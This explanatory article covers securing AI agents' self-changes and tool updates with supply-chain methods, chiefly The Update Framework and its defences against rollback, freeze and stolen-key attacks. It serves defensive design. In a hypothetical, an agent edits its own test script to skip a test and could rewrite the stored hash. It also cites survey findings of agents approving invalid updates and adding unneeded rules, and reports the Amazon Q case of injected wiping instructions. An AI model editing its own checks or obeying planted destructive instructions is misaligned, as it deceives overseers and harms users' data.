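# Governing agent self-modification and tool acquisition with software supply-chain security methods

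## How agents change and what software update security checks

An AI agent is an AI model together with its harness, the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. The harness holds the prompts, the connections to tools, the memory and the control code. A coding agent, for example, reads a software project, edits files, runs tests and tries again when the tests fail. Most agents change after release. They install new tools, receive new versions of old ones, switch to newer models and sometimes rewrite parts of themselves. Any of these changes can bring in faulty or malicious code, which the agent may then run with access to its user's files and passwords.

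Software supply-chain security addresses an older form of the same problem, which is how a computer should decide which new code to accept. The supply chain is everything between a programmer's source code and the program on a user's machine, including the computers that turn source code into an installable package (the "build") and the sites that distribute it. Engineers have developed file fingerprints, digital signatures, build records and rules for accepting updates. How well these methods work for agents depends a good deal on who wrote the change.

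### Four changes to one agent

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey by Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes changes to the program an agent is working on from changes to the agent itself. Fixing a bug in a customer's website changes the program, while a note, script or rule that the agent keeps and reuses in later tasks changes the agent. Self-modification means that the agent writes or selects a lasting change to its own code, instructions, memory, tools or model.

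Suppose a small team uses a coding agent to maintain a web shop. Over a few months the agent goes through four changes.

| Change | Who writes it | Who approves it | Who installs it | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installs a skill | An outside author | A developer, or the agent if its settings allow | The harness | A folder on the developer's machine or in the project |
| Receives a new version of a tool | The tool's maintainer | Possibly nobody, where updates are automatic | An updater program, or the maintainer | The developer's machine or the maintainer's server |
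| Moves to a new model | The company that trains the model | The developer who picks the model, or the provider | The provider | The provider's servers |
| Edits its own test runner | The agent | A developer, if the harness asks for permission | The agent, by saving the file | The project folder |

A skill is an installable package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent reads and follows. In the open Agent Skills format, it is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which holds the skill's name, description and instructions. The team's new skill has a page of instructions and a short script, run_tests.sh, that runs the shop's tests and prints "pass" or "fail". Skills often come in a plugin, a package that adds tools, skills or other functions to an agent. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can install a plugin for one person or for everyone on a project,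 so one developer's approval can change several colleagues' agents. Anthropic's *Discover plugins* warns users to read a plugin's details before installing it, because the plugin can run tool servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points).

Tools are programs or services that an agent can call, such as a database client. Their maintainers keep publishing new versions, and the original approval often carries over to them. Anthropic explains that the owner of a Claude Code plugin catalogue updates it by pushing changes to a repository, after which users refresh their local copies. The consultancy Rubinlake reports in *Claude Code Plugin Marketplace Trial*, its summary of the documentation, that official catalogues update automatically by default and third-party ones do not. A developer who approved a tool in March may therefore be running a very different version in June.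 If the tool runs on its maintainer's server, it can change without any change to the developer's machine.

An agent can also move to a new model without its developer noticing. Claude Code accepts short names such as "opus", which refer to whichever version Anthropic currently recommends. A developer can avoid unexpected changes by giving the full name of a specific version. Starting with the 4.6 generation, Anthropic does not change the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) behind an existing full name, and it gives each updated model a new name.

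The last change involves nobody outside the team. One of the shop's tests is slow and sometimes fails for no good reason, so the agent adds a line to run_tests.sh that skips it. The edit may be sensible, but it also changes how the agent will judge its later work, because the agent treats a "pass" from the script as the signal that a task is finished. Zhou and colleagues point out that a misleading note in memory affects the tasks that retrieve it, whereas a changed validation rule can affect every task that passes through the harness.

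Products differ in whether a user must approve the changes an agent makes to itself. Google's Gemini CLI applies the memories and skills it drafts only after a user approves them. Claude Code writes its own memory for a project, which the user can read and edit afterwards. Most of the fourteen products in the survey by Zhou and colleagues change only notes, skills and similar resources. Three change the harness, and none is publicly documented to retrain its model on a user's project. Research systems go further, up to the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that edits its own code.

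### What a hash, a signature, a pin and a build record prove

A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. The common SHA-256 method gives 64 characters whatever the file's size, and changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash. If the developer knows the right hash for run_tests.sh as the skill's author published it, a match proves that the script arrived intact. It does not prove who wrote the script, because an attacker who controls the web page that lists both the script and its hash can replace both.

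The author's software computes a signature from the script and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed that exact script. It doesn't show whether the code is harmless, so a script that copies the team's passwords to a stranger's server can still have a valid signature. So can a script that a thief signed with a stolen key, or a two-year-old script with a well-known flaw.

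Developers usually fetch packages from a registry, a public or private catalogue such as npm, the main one for JavaScript. A package's presence there shows that someone with publishing rights to that name uploaded it, but whether anyone examined it depends on the registry. To avoid unexpected new versions, a team can set a pin, a rule that allows only one exact version of a package. A pin to "version 1.2" works only as long as the registry keeps serving the same file under that label. Pinning to the file's hash removes that dependence. Either kind of pin blocks fixes as well as attacks in later versions, and if the pinned version was already malicious, the team installs it every time.

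Provenance is a verifiable record of where a file came from and how it was built. If an npm package has one, the record includes the build environment, the exact version of the source code, the build instructions file and an entry in a public log, according to npm's *Viewing package provenance*. The developer can use that record to find the source of run_tests.sh, but somebody still has to read it. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, cautions in *Build provenance for all package registries* that provenance guarantees only that the links to the source are real, not that the package is secure or trustworthy.

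Once the agent has added its line to run_tests.sh, the file's hash is different, the author's signature no longer verifies, and a pin to the old hash would reject the file. The checks correctly detect the change, but they cannot distinguish a sensible repair from an edit that hides failures. If the agent can also edit the project file that stores the expected hash, it can write in the new value and the hashes will match again.

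### Sigstore, SLSA and the software bill of materials

Secret keys can be lost or stolen. Sigstore, an open-source project, replaces the long-lived key with an identity. The author's software creates a fresh pair of keys and sends the public one to a certificate authority, along with a token from a login service that proves an email address or, for automated builds, names the build process. The authority returns a short-lived certificate that binds the key to that identity. The software signs the file, discards the secret key, and enters the signature in a public log that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from. A verifier, the program that checks a change before it takes effect, then checks the signature, the certificate, the log entry, and whether the identity matches the one it expects. Authors can watch the log for signatures they didn't make. Passing these checks still shows only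 who signed the file, and even that depends on nobody else obtaining the login token.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far users can trust the record of how software was built, called its provenance. Its Build levels run from 0, which has no requirements, to 3. Level 1 requires provenance, but it is easy to forge. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to generate and sign the provenance, which exposes tampering after the build. Level 3 also requires the service to keep builds from influencing one another and to keep its signing secrets out of reach of the code it is building, which guards against tampering during the build. No level covers code quality, malicious producers, or a package's dependencies.

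SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) reconstructs a May 2026 attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages, that showed why the difference between Levels 2 and 3 matters. The attacker proposed a change to the project from an outside copy, and a badly configured automatic job ran the attacker's code with the project's privileges. That code planted malicious files in a cache that the project's release job later loaded. There, it read the login token from the build machine's memory, signed through Sigstore and published directly to npm. The attacker compromised 84 package files across 42 TanStack packages, and the code spread as a worm to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. Every TanStack file carried valid provenance that identified the correct project and release job.

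Several news reports said the packages met SLSA Level 3. The SLSA project replied that npm's provenance reaches only Level 2 and that a Level 3 service would have blocked the poisoned cache. The project is defending its own scheme, but its published requirements do forbid this use of a shared cache. It also concedes that an attacker who fully controls the code inside a trusted build can still obtain a correct record of a bad build. Other evidence did reveal the attack, since both release jobs that published malicious packages had ended in failure. An alert for packages published by failed jobs could have cut hours from the exposure.

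A software bill of materials, or SBOM, records what is inside a program. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with 17 partner agencies, describes it as a nested list of ingredients. The list gives each component's name, producer, version and hash, among other details, and its author signs the whole list. When researchers discover a flaw in a component, an organisation can search its SBOMs and find within minutes which programs contain that component. The SBOM itself contains no assessment of the components.

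This format suits agents poorly in two respects. An SBOM may leave out files that are not code, and the guidance defines the component hash for executable files. A list that meets every requirement would therefore normally include the script run_tests.sh but could omit SKILL.md, the page of instructions that steers the agent. The guidance also calls for a new SBOM with each version of a program. CISA already worries that cloud software changes too often for suppliers and customers to keep up with the lists, and an agent that revises its own scripts several times a day would create the same problem.

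### At installation, at each update and during execution

A check before first use is the most familiar of the three. For a tool, skill or plugin, it is an admission review, in which a person or program reads the package, looks at who published it and decides whether to allow it. The timing matters because some packages run code as soon as they are installed. *Package attestation*, a guide from the cryptocurrency wallet maker Ledger, contrasts a policy that blocks untrusted packages before installation with npm's signature audit, a separate command that a developer runs afterwards. The audit can reveal a bad package only after it is already on the machine.

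An update allows more checks than a first installation because the machine can compare the new version with the old one. It can check whether both come from the same source, whether the new version is actually newer, and whether it requests more access. Automatic updating removes the human from this step, so the decision depends entirely on the verifier's rules.

Checks during execution apply to behaviour. A harness can ask the user before the agent runs a risky command, or confine a script to one folder. In Claude Code, a hook can block a change to the settings while the agent is working. These checks are especially important for written instructions, because a sentence in SKILL.md has no effect until a model reads it, and its effect then depends on the model and the task.

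Self-written changes tend to slip past installation and update checks, since the agent downloads nothing and installs the change just by saving the file. Zhou and colleagues describe a sequence in which the agent observes a problem, proposes a change, adopts it and reuses it later. A verifier can check the change between proposal and adoption, provided that something makes the agent wait at that point. The verifier should also be independent of the agent. The survey cites experiments in which agents' own checks confidently approved invalid updates, and others in which agents added lasting rules to their harness in response to failures that had never happened, in 15 of 60 runs.

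Designers of update security were guarding against attackers outside the machine that receives the update. TUF's *Overview*, which introduces The Update Framework, a design for protecting update systems, lists what such an attacker might do: keep serving the same old file to hide a new update from a machine, pass off an outdated version as new, or sign malware with a stolen key. In each case, the machine itself applies the rules faithfully. Even Firefox, which the overview gives as an example of a program that updates itself, installs versions that other people wrote. An agent, by contrast, may write the update, choose it, or have permission to edit the program that checks it. This raises the question of whether methods that protect a machine from outsiders can also govern changes that the machine makes to itself.

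## The Update Framework: detecting old, withheld and mismatched updates

A faulty skill's signature stays valid after its author publishes a fix, so an attacker who can answer a machine's download requests can send the old version without forging anything. The Update Framework (TUF) addresses this by adding signed metadata files that list the versions, hashes, expiry dates and authorised keys for updates. The client, the program that fetches updates on a user's machine, compares each new metadata file with the one it stored last time.

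### From Linux package managers to a general design

The idea grew out of research on package managers, the programs that install and update software on Linux and similar systems. Cappos, Samuel and colleagues (2008) examined ten of them in *A Look In the Mirror*. They assumed an attacker who had no signing keys but could answer a package manager's requests and had a collection of old packages with known flaws. Three of the ten package managers checked no signatures, so the attacker could send them any program. The other seven checked signatures on packages or on lists of packages, but the attacker could still hide new releases from all seven by repeating old answers.

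An attacker could easily get into a position to answer those requests, because most Linux distributions rely on mirrors, which are copies of the main server run by outside organisations. The researchers used false credentials to apply to run official mirrors for five distributions, and all five accepted the applications. They estimated that an attacker with one mirror could compromise or crash hundreds to thousands of machines a week. In *Attacks on Package Managers*, a web page about the research, Cappos and colleagues use the encryption library OpenSSL as an example. A malicious mirror can keep a machine on an insecure version of OpenSSL by sending an old list of files, because the signature on the old list is still valid.

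The study recommended that package managers refuse any list older than the last one they saw, and that lists carry an expiry date. A research system called Stork already compared each list with the last one, which protected it against older lists but not against an attacker who kept resending the latest list it had seen.

Work on TUF began in late 2009. According to its specification, TUF's core ideas come from the research on package managers, and its reference implementation builds on Thandy, an updater for the anonymity software Tor. TUF's designers wanted something that could secure any update system, not just Tor's. The Python Software Foundation took its first practical steps towards deploying TUF in October 2020, according to The Update Framework's *News*, and Sigstore began using parts of the design for its root keys in 2021.

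The specification still changes in small steps. In January 2026, Cappos and Pühringer (2026), in *Update TUF threshold information and editor details*, raised it to version 1.0.34 to clarify that every role must require at least one signature. By November 2026 it had reached at least 1.0.36, the version named in *Tool release metadata v1*, which describes how the open-source software project Morphir distributes its developer tools with TUF.

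### Four roles and what each one signs

TUF divides the work of signing among roles. Each role has its own keys, and a client accepts those keys only for that role's file. Suppose that the registry that supplies the web shop's testing skill uses TUF. It would publish at least these four metadata files:

| Role | What its file contains | Longest lifetime Morphir recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys that each role may use | 366 days |
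| Targets | The size and hash of each file that users can install | 30 days |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | 7 days |
| Timestamp | The version number and hash of the current snapshot file | 24 hours |

Every metadata file also has its own version number and expiry date. The version number counts editions of the metadata file, not releases of the software, so edition 12 of the targets file might describe release 1.4 of the skill.

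Trust starts with the root file, and the client's first copy has to arrive with the client program by a route the user already trusts, because TUF cannot make a first installation safe. Holders of the root keys rarely sign anything with them, so they can keep the keys offline.

The targets role signs a description of the skill, not the skill itself. It can also delegate, letting someone else sign for some of the files. The registry could allow the skill's author to sign for files under "skills/" and the maintainer of a database client to sign for files under "tools/". Each would then publish a separate targets file. The client checks a file's path against every delegation that leads to it, so the skill's author cannot use that permission to replace the database client.

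The snapshot file records which versions of all these targets files belong together, and the timestamp file identifies the latest snapshot. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* gives reasons for keeping the two files separate. Clients download the timestamp very often, so it should be small, while the snapshot grows with every delegation. An automated job also has to re-sign the timestamp at short intervals, so the timestamp key must be on a networked server, where an attacker is more likely to reach it, while the snapshot key can stay offline.

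Busy registries give up that last advantage. Kuppusamy, Diaz and Cappos (2017) point out in *Mercury* that developers on registries such as PyPI, the main one for Python, can publish changes every few minutes and expect users to get them immediately. Nobody can fetch an offline key that often, so these registries keep the snapshot key on the server too.

### The client's checks, in order

TUF's specification fixes the order in which a client checks an update:

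1. **Start time.** The client records the time and uses it for every expiry check. A file that is valid when the update begins therefore cannot expire halfway through.
2. **Root.** The client loads its stored root file, say version 3, and asks for version 4, then version 5, until there are no more. Each must be exactly one higher than the last and have enough signatures from both the old and the new root keys. The stored file may have expired, because the client is about to look for a replacement, but the last one it reaches must be current.
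3. **Timestamp.** The client checks the signature against the keys in the root file, then the version number, then the expiry date. It also refuses a timestamp that points to an older snapshot than the previous timestamp did.
4. **Snapshot.** The file must match the version number in the timestamp, and the hash if there is one, and have a valid signature. No targets file may have a lower version number than in the stored snapshot, and none may have disappeared from the list. The snapshot must not have expired.
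5. **Targets.** The client compares the targets file with the snapshot and checks its signature and expiry date. If this file does not describe the software that the client wants, the client searches the delegated files in their order of priority.
6. **The software.** The client downloads the file, up to the size given in the targets metadata, and compares its hash. Only then can the application use it.

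The client checks each metadata file against information in the previous one, so an attacker cannot change one file without creating a mismatch. The client also limits the size of every download, which stops an attacker from filling its disk with an endless file.

Suppose that at noon on Monday the registry publishes repaired versions of two packages, the testing skill and the database client that the shop's tests use. Its metadata would change as follows:

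| File | Version on Monday at 09:00 | Version on Monday at 12:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Root | 3 | 3 |
| Timestamp | 41 | 42 |
| Snapshot | 27 | 28 |
| Targets | 12 | 12 |
| Delegated targets for skills | 8 | 9 |
| Delegated targets for tools | 5 | 6 |

A client that last checked at 09:00 finds no root version 4 and keeps version 3. It accepts timestamp 42 because 42 is higher than 41, and fetches the snapshot listed there, version 28. The snapshot shows that the skills file is now at version 9, so the client downloads that file, finds the hash of the repaired skill, and fetches the skill.

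### Rollback and freeze attacks

In a rollback attack, an attacker tries to make a client accept a version older than one it has already recorded as available. Suppose the client trusts version 41 of the timestamp file and the attacker sends version 40. The signature is genuine and the file may not have expired, but the client discards it because 40 is lower than 41. The client then stops the update and reports a possible rollback attack.

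This protection depends on the stored copy. A new machine has no earlier timestamp to compare against, so it would accept version 40 until that version expired. Deleting the stored files on an old machine would have the same effect.

In a freeze attack, the attacker hides new updates by replaying the latest answer the client has already seen. After the registry publishes its repairs at noon, the attacker keeps sending timestamp 41. The client cannot tell this apart from a day on which nobody has published anything. Under TUF's rules, a client that receives the version it already has should discard it and stop without raising an error.

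The expiry date limits how long this can work. If the registry signed timestamp 41 at 09:00 on Monday with a lifetime of 24 hours, it expires at 09:00 on Tuesday, so the attacker can hide the noon repairs for 21 hours before the client can detect a problem. In general, if timestamps last *L* hours and the registry signs a new one every *r* hours, an attacker who starts from the last timestamp before a repair can hide the repair for between *L* − *r* and *L* hours. With a lifetime of 24 hours and a new signature every six, that is between 18 and 24 hours.

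Programmers have to be careful with this rule, because the specification's 2024 text puts the version comparison before the expiry check. A client that followed the steps literally would receive timestamp 41 again on Wednesday, find that it already had that version, and stop without an error before checking the expiry date. Elsewhere, the specification forbids clients to trust an expired file, so the client also has to check the expiry date of the copy it already holds. Otherwise, the freeze could continue unnoticed.

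A client can also be left with old metadata because it checks for updates too rarely. Sigstore noted in a bug report that its TUF client normally looked for new metadata only after the stored timestamp had expired. If the project replaced faulty metadata before then, programs using the client would miss the replacement. The report concluded that this undermined TUF's guarantees. In another Sigstore discussion, *TUF client workflow*, one participant replied that some operators may want to choose when their clients check for updates. That is reasonable for machines with poor connections, but each postponed check lengthens the time a user can go without a fix.

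Expiry checks also need a roughly correct clock. The developer's machine will accept timestamp 41 until Thursday morning if its clock is two days slow, and will reject timestamps the registry has just signed if it is two days fast. The specification lists this as an open question, since many users' clocks are wrong, and suggests TUF may need a mode for machines whose clocks are supposed to be wrong.

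### Mix-and-match attacks

An attacker can also combine genuine files that were never current together. In the example, the attacker might offer the new skills file, version 9, with the old tools file, version 5. The developer would get the repaired skill but the faulty database client. Both files have valid signatures, and neither is likely to have expired, since their lifetime is 30 days.

A client with snapshot 28 rejects this combination because the snapshot lists version 6 of the tools file. The attacker could try sending snapshot 27, which lists version 5, but its hash would not match the one in timestamp 42. Writing a new snapshot that lists versions 9 and 5 would require the snapshot key. The attacker's only other option is to send the complete set of Monday morning's files, starting with timestamp 41, but a client that has already seen timestamp 42 will treat that as a rollback.

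An attacker without keys can therefore send only complete sets of files that the registry published. Some Linux package managers already had this protection in 2008. Cappos and colleagues found that APT, APT-RPM and YaST signed a list covering all their package information, which prevented a mirror from mixing packages from different dates. But none of the three checked that a new list was more recent than the last one, so a mirror could still send a complete old set.

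### Fast-forward attacks

The snapshot also protects software that the user has not installed yet. If the developer has never used the database client, the machine has no old copy to compare with a new one. But the stored snapshot already lists version 6 of the tools file, so an attacker cannot offer version 5 when the developer installs the database client.

This protection used to require large downloads. Kuppusamy and colleagues explain that earlier versions of TUF made each client download the signed metadata of every project in the registry, including projects its user would never install. They calculated that existing methods would add monthly downloads of two to three times the size of an average package for each user of a busy registry. Their system, Mercury, puts only the projects' version numbers in the snapshot, and the client downloads the full metadata only for the packages it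 wants. They estimated that on PyPI this would reduce the added monthly download to about 3.5% of the size of an average package. TUF has since adopted the method.

The saving created a new weakness, because clients now depend on the registry for the version numbers. An attacker who breaks into the registry's server and obtains the timestamp and snapshot keys can sign timestamp 900,000 and a snapshot that lists the skills file at version 900,000. Both numbers are higher than those the client has stored, so it accepts and stores the two files. The update then fails, because the real skills file is still at version 9 and the attacker doesn't have the author's key to sign another. When the registry's operators regain control and publish timestamp 43, the client compares it with the stored 900,000 and reports a rollback attack.

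This is a fast-forward attack, in which an inflated version number makes genuine updates look old. The operators could try to continue from 900,001, but the skill's author would also have to publish a matching version. If the attacker chose the highest number the software can store, no higher number is available.

To recover under TUF, the operators publish a new root file, version 4, that lists new keys for the timestamp and snapshot roles. When the client reaches this file during its root check, it deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot. It then has no earlier timestamp to compare with timestamp 43, so it accepts timestamp 43 if the new key's signature is valid and the file has not expired. The client no longer accepts the attacker's old keys, which prevents a repeat of the attack.

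For that one update, the client has lost the record that protected it against older files, so like a new machine it must rely on the new keys and the expiry dates. It must also download the full list of version numbers again. Kuppusamy and colleagues report that this download is 48% of the size of an average package, while the two methods they compared it with needed 1,152% and 3,092%.

### What TUF leaves to the application

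TUF cannot guarantee that an update arrives, because an attacker who controls the network can drop every request. Under The Update Framework's *Security*, a client need only recognise that there may be updates it has been unable to obtain. A client with several mirrors can try another, but if the attacker controls them all or sits between the user and the internet, the user needs a different connection.

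Attackers may also be able to keep users on an old release by making the update hang. The security company X41 (2022) audited the reference client and found that a specially prepared metadata file could make Python's parser hang, typically for a few minutes. The auditors worried that frustrated users might cancel the update.

TUF also doesn't look inside the files it distributes. It treats a program, a text file or a package of many files as just a name, a size and a hash. If the skill's author signs a SKILL.md with harmful instructions, TUF will deliver it intact. TUF doesn't compare release numbers either. A publisher can sign a new edition of the targets file that points to release 1.3 of a skill instead of 1.4, and the client will accept it because the edition number has gone up. This lets a publisher carry out a restoration, an authorised return to an earlier version, without triggering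 the rollback check.

When a check fails, TUF reports the error and leaves the response to the application, which could warn the user, try again later or stop working. Applications can also weaken the checks. The documentation for a Rust TUF library on Docs.rs includes an example that opens metadata with expiry enforcement set to "Unsafe". This setting is useful for reading an archive, but a client that used it for ordinary updates would lose its defence against freeze attacks.

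### Short expiry dates when a publisher goes offline

A short timestamp lifetime limits how long an attacker can withhold updates, but it also gives the publisher less time to fix a signing failure. Suppose the registry's signing job breaks on Friday evening and nobody notices until Monday. With a 24-hour lifetime, the last timestamp expires on Saturday, and every client rejects the registry's metadata for the rest of the weekend. To a client, this outage looks the same as a freeze attack.

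The formula for freeze attacks also applies when the job breaks down. The newest timestamp then has between *L* − *r* and *L* hours left, so the operators have that long to repair the job. Reducing the longest possible freeze also reduces the time they have for repairs. Signing more often helps a little because it raises the minimum repair time, but the maximum stays at *L*.

Morphir recommends that its timestamps expire within 24 hours, while an example in Red Hat's *Updating The Update Framework metadata files* uses ten days. With ten days, a registry could be down for a week without its timestamp expiring, but an attacker could hide an urgent repair for most of a week or longer. Ten days seems long to me for a registry of agent skills, where a malicious version might run within minutes of installation.

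The other files expire more slowly because people may have to sign them. If a skill's author is its only signer and goes away for six weeks, a 30-day targets file will expire even though nothing is wrong with the skill. An abandoned skill will eventually become impossible to install. The registry's operators may want this, since nobody is repairing the skill, but users who depend on it will have to find a replacement.

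The root file lasts longest, often about a year. An attacker who controls the registry can withhold a new root file without stealing any root keys, and clients will keep trusting the old one until it expires. A draft change to the specification from March 2026 acknowledges that such a distant expiry date does little to prevent this, and advises operators to replace the timestamp keys whenever they publish a new root file (The Update Framework, 2026). A client with the old root file then cannot verify any new timestamp, so the attacker can only replay old ones, which soon expire. This reduces the possible freeze from months to the lifetime of a timestamp.

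Applications can make outages less disruptive by treating installed software differently from new software. Under Morphir's rules, expired metadata prevents a client from choosing a new release, but an installed release continues to run. The client still checks that the release's files are unchanged, and it blocks any release it knows the publisher has revoked. A weekend outage would therefore prevent new installations but let people keep working. However, a machine under a freeze attack can also keep running a faulty release if the attacker cut it off before it learned of the revocation.

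## Stolen signing keys: what TUF contains and how coding-agent releases were hijacked

TUF's defences against old and withheld updates work against an attacker who has no signing keys. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) examines how much protection remains after an attacker steals some of them. It compares 16 update systems, including those for Firefox, Google's desktop programs and several Linux distributions. Every system that checked signatures accepted files signed with a single key. An attacker who stole that key and could respond to a machine's update requests could install malware, and many publishers had no secure way to tell machines to stop trusting the key.

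In Samuel and colleagues' threat model, the attacker has at least one stolen key, may collect more over time, and can answer the client's requests. The attack succeeds if the client installs anything other than the newest version, or keeps an old one without noticing a problem. They treat anyone who can get arbitrary files signed as having the key. They also assume that the publisher manages its source code securely, so their design does not cover malicious changes to it.

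### Fedora and Red Hat in 2008

In August 2008 an intruder broke into the server that Fedora, a Linux distribution, used to sign its packages. The signing key was on that server, protected by a passphrase that staff typed in whenever they signed packages. An intruder who recorded their keystrokes could have used the key to take over any Fedora machine that installed or updated software. Fedora replaced the key but delivered the new one in a package signed with the old one. Anyone who had stolen the old key could have sent out their own replacement key in the same way.

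At about the same time, an intruder gained access to one of Red Hat's signing systems and used it to sign several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines. Red Hat believed the key itself was safe because it was in custom hardware, and only someone physically present could extract it. The hardware prevented the intruder from copying the key but not from using it. Once the malicious packages had valid signatures, Red Hat had no secure way to make its customers' machines reject them.

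In both cases, trust in the software depended on one key that no higher authority could revoke. TUF's root role is that higher authority. TUF also signs a current list of files instead of the packages themselves, so a publisher can withdraw a bad package by leaving it out of the next list.

### What an attacker gains from each set of keys

Samuel and colleagues worked out what an attacker could do with each role's keys. They call the snapshot role "release". In the table, having a role's keys means having enough of them to sign for that role.

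| Keys the attacker has | Can the attacker install malware? | Can the attacker hide updates after the timestamp should have expired? | Can the attacker combine files from different dates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | Yes, until the snapshot, targets or root file expires | No |
| Snapshot | No | No | No |
| Targets | No | No | No |
| Timestamp and snapshot | No | Yes, until the targets or root file expires | Yes |
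| Timestamp and targets | No | Yes, until the snapshot, targets or root file expires | No |
| Snapshot and targets | No | No | No |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | Yes, until the root file expires | Yes |
| Root | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An attacker with the timestamp key can sign a new timestamp every day that points to the same old snapshot. Under Morphir's recommended lifetimes, this extends the longest possible freeze from 24 hours to seven days, when the snapshot expires. An attacker who also has the snapshot key can re-sign the snapshot too, which extends the limit to 30 days, when the targets file expires.

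An attacker with those two keys could also mount a mix-and-match attack. After Monday's repairs in the earlier example, the attacker could write a snapshot that lists the repaired skill with the faulty database client, and a machine that last checked at 09:00 would accept it. A machine that had already received the new version number of the database client's metadata would reject that snapshot because it lists an older version.

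A thief who has just the targets key can sign a targets file that describes malware, but the TUF client will accept only the version listed in the snapshot. A thief with the skill author's delegated key could not replace the database client, even with the timestamp and snapshot keys as well. A thief with enough root keys needs no others, because they can sign a new root file that assigns every role to their own keys.

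### Online keys leave the targets keys as the main barrier

Busy registries keep the timestamp and snapshot keys on a server, so an attacker can steal both in one break-in. After that, only the targets keys prevent the attacker from installing malware.

An attacker with the skill author's key may not need to break into the server. If the attacker can also upload files under the author's account, the registry's automated job will list the correctly signed skills file in the next snapshot and sign that snapshot. Samuel and colleagues acknowledge that automated signing can leave the targets role with "essentially full responsibility" for the content of updates.

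The Update Framework's specification forbids online keys for any role that clients ultimately trust for the files they install. This rule is easy to follow for a project that releases software once a month, but much harder for one that publishes a test version every night.

Samuel and colleagues describe a key's risk as the probability of its theft multiplied by the damage a thief could do. They concede that nobody can measure either factor well, but they still use the product to guide the design, so a key that has to be on a server should have as little authority as possible. They consider one key enough for the timestamp role and usually for the snapshot role. They recommend several keys for the root and targets roles, and they think even a small project can manage two keys that must both sign.

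### What a threshold is worth

A threshold is the number of different keys that must sign before a client trusts a statement. Suppose the skill's author and two colleagues each keep one key, and clients require signatures from any two. If an attacker has a 5% chance of stealing each key in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of the attacker getting at least two keys is:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.007125 + 0.000125 = 0.00725

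The first term covers the three ways to steal exactly two keys, and the second covers the theft of all three. The total is 0.725%, about a seventh of the risk with a single key.

A higher threshold is not always better, because people also lose keys. If each key also has an independent 5% chance of being lost for good, the options compare as follows:

| Rule | Chance that a thief can sign | Chance that the publisher can no longer sign |
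|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 5% |
| Two of two | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Two of three | 0.725% | 0.725% |
| Three of three | 0.0125% | 14.3% |

Two of three is the only rule here that improves on a single key in both respects. If a publisher can no longer sign for the targets role, the root role can appoint new keys. The root role has no such remedy, so the last column matters more for the root role.

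The calculation depends heavily on the keys being compromised independently. If two of the three keys are on the same laptop, an attacker who breaks into it can produce two signatures. If the chance of a break-in is 5%, the rule then fails 5% of the time, and the third key adds no protection against theft. Samuel and colleagues advise publishers to keep keys on separate systems and encrypt them with different passwords. They warn that a small organisation with too many keys will tend to store them together.

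Keys on separate machines can still share a weakness. If there is a 2% chance that the program that generated all three keys made them predictable, the chance of failure rises from 0.725% to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00725, or about 2.7%, nearly four times as high. Samuel and colleagues cite several cases of faulty key generation, including a flaw in the random number generator that Debian, another Linux distribution, repaired in 2008. An attacker can often work out a secret key generated this way quickly, without breaking into anything.

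They therefore recommend using different types of key and different programs to generate them. Their own software, however, supported only RSA, a widely used signature method, and included only one library for generating keys, though publishers could import RSA keys made with other programs.

The signers also have to judge each release independently. If all three colleagues sign whatever the release system sends them, an attacker who controls that system gets three valid signatures without stealing any keys.

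### Replacing stolen keys

A publisher can revoke a key explicitly, by telling clients to stop trusting it, or implicitly, by letting its signatures expire. Explicit revocation is faster, but an attacker can keep the revocation message from reaching clients, so TUF uses both.

To revoke a targets, snapshot or timestamp key, the root key holders sign a new root file that no longer lists it. If a thief has the skill author's key, the holders of the registry's targets keys can remove it from the delegation in the same way. Replacing keys regularly also helps against thefts that nobody has noticed. An attacker might steal one of the author's three keys in January and another in June. If the author replaced all three in March, the attacker would have only one working key in June.

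Replacing a root key takes more care, because the root file itself lists the root keys that clients should trust. Suppose root version 3 lists keys A, B and C, requires two signatures, and a thief has A. The publisher writes version 4, which replaces A with a new key, D. TUF requires version 4 to have enough signatures to meet the thresholds set in both versions. B and C are on both lists, so their two signatures are enough. If the publisher replaced all three keys with D, E and F, version 4 would need two signatures from the old keys and two from the new ones.

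The old keys' signatures prove that the publisher authorised the change. Requiring signatures from the new keys as well confirms that somebody holds them, so a mistake in the key list cannot lock the publisher out. A thief with only key A cannot start a competing version 4, because A alone doesn't meet the old threshold.

Clients step through the root files one at a time, so the publisher has to keep every version available for machines that have been switched off for a long time. But a thief who obtains two retired keys from version 3 can sign a false version 4, and a laptop that last saw version 3 will accept it. Publishers therefore have good reason to destroy retired root keys, even though up-to-date clients no longer trust them.

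The method fails if a thief holds a threshold of the current root keys, such as A and B. The thief and the publisher can then both sign a valid version 4, and clients cannot tell which one is genuine. A client that receives the thief's version first will trust the thief's keys from then on and reject the publisher's later root files. If the publisher loses two keys in a fire, it cannot sign version 4.

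In either case, the publisher has to make the repair outside TUF, for example with a new installer that users get through a channel they already trust. After a theft, a new root file may not be enough. The Update Framework's specification advises publishers to assume that the attackers have installed malware and taken over the affected machines, and it calls safe recovery "nearly impossible".

### Amazon Q, July 2025

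Amazon Q Developer, a coding agent that works inside the editor Visual Studio Code, had nearly one million installations there, according to mbgsec's *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025). In July 2025 Amazon released version 1.84.0, which contained an intruder's instructions to the agent. The instructions were to return the system to a near-factory state and delete files and cloud resources, according to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*.

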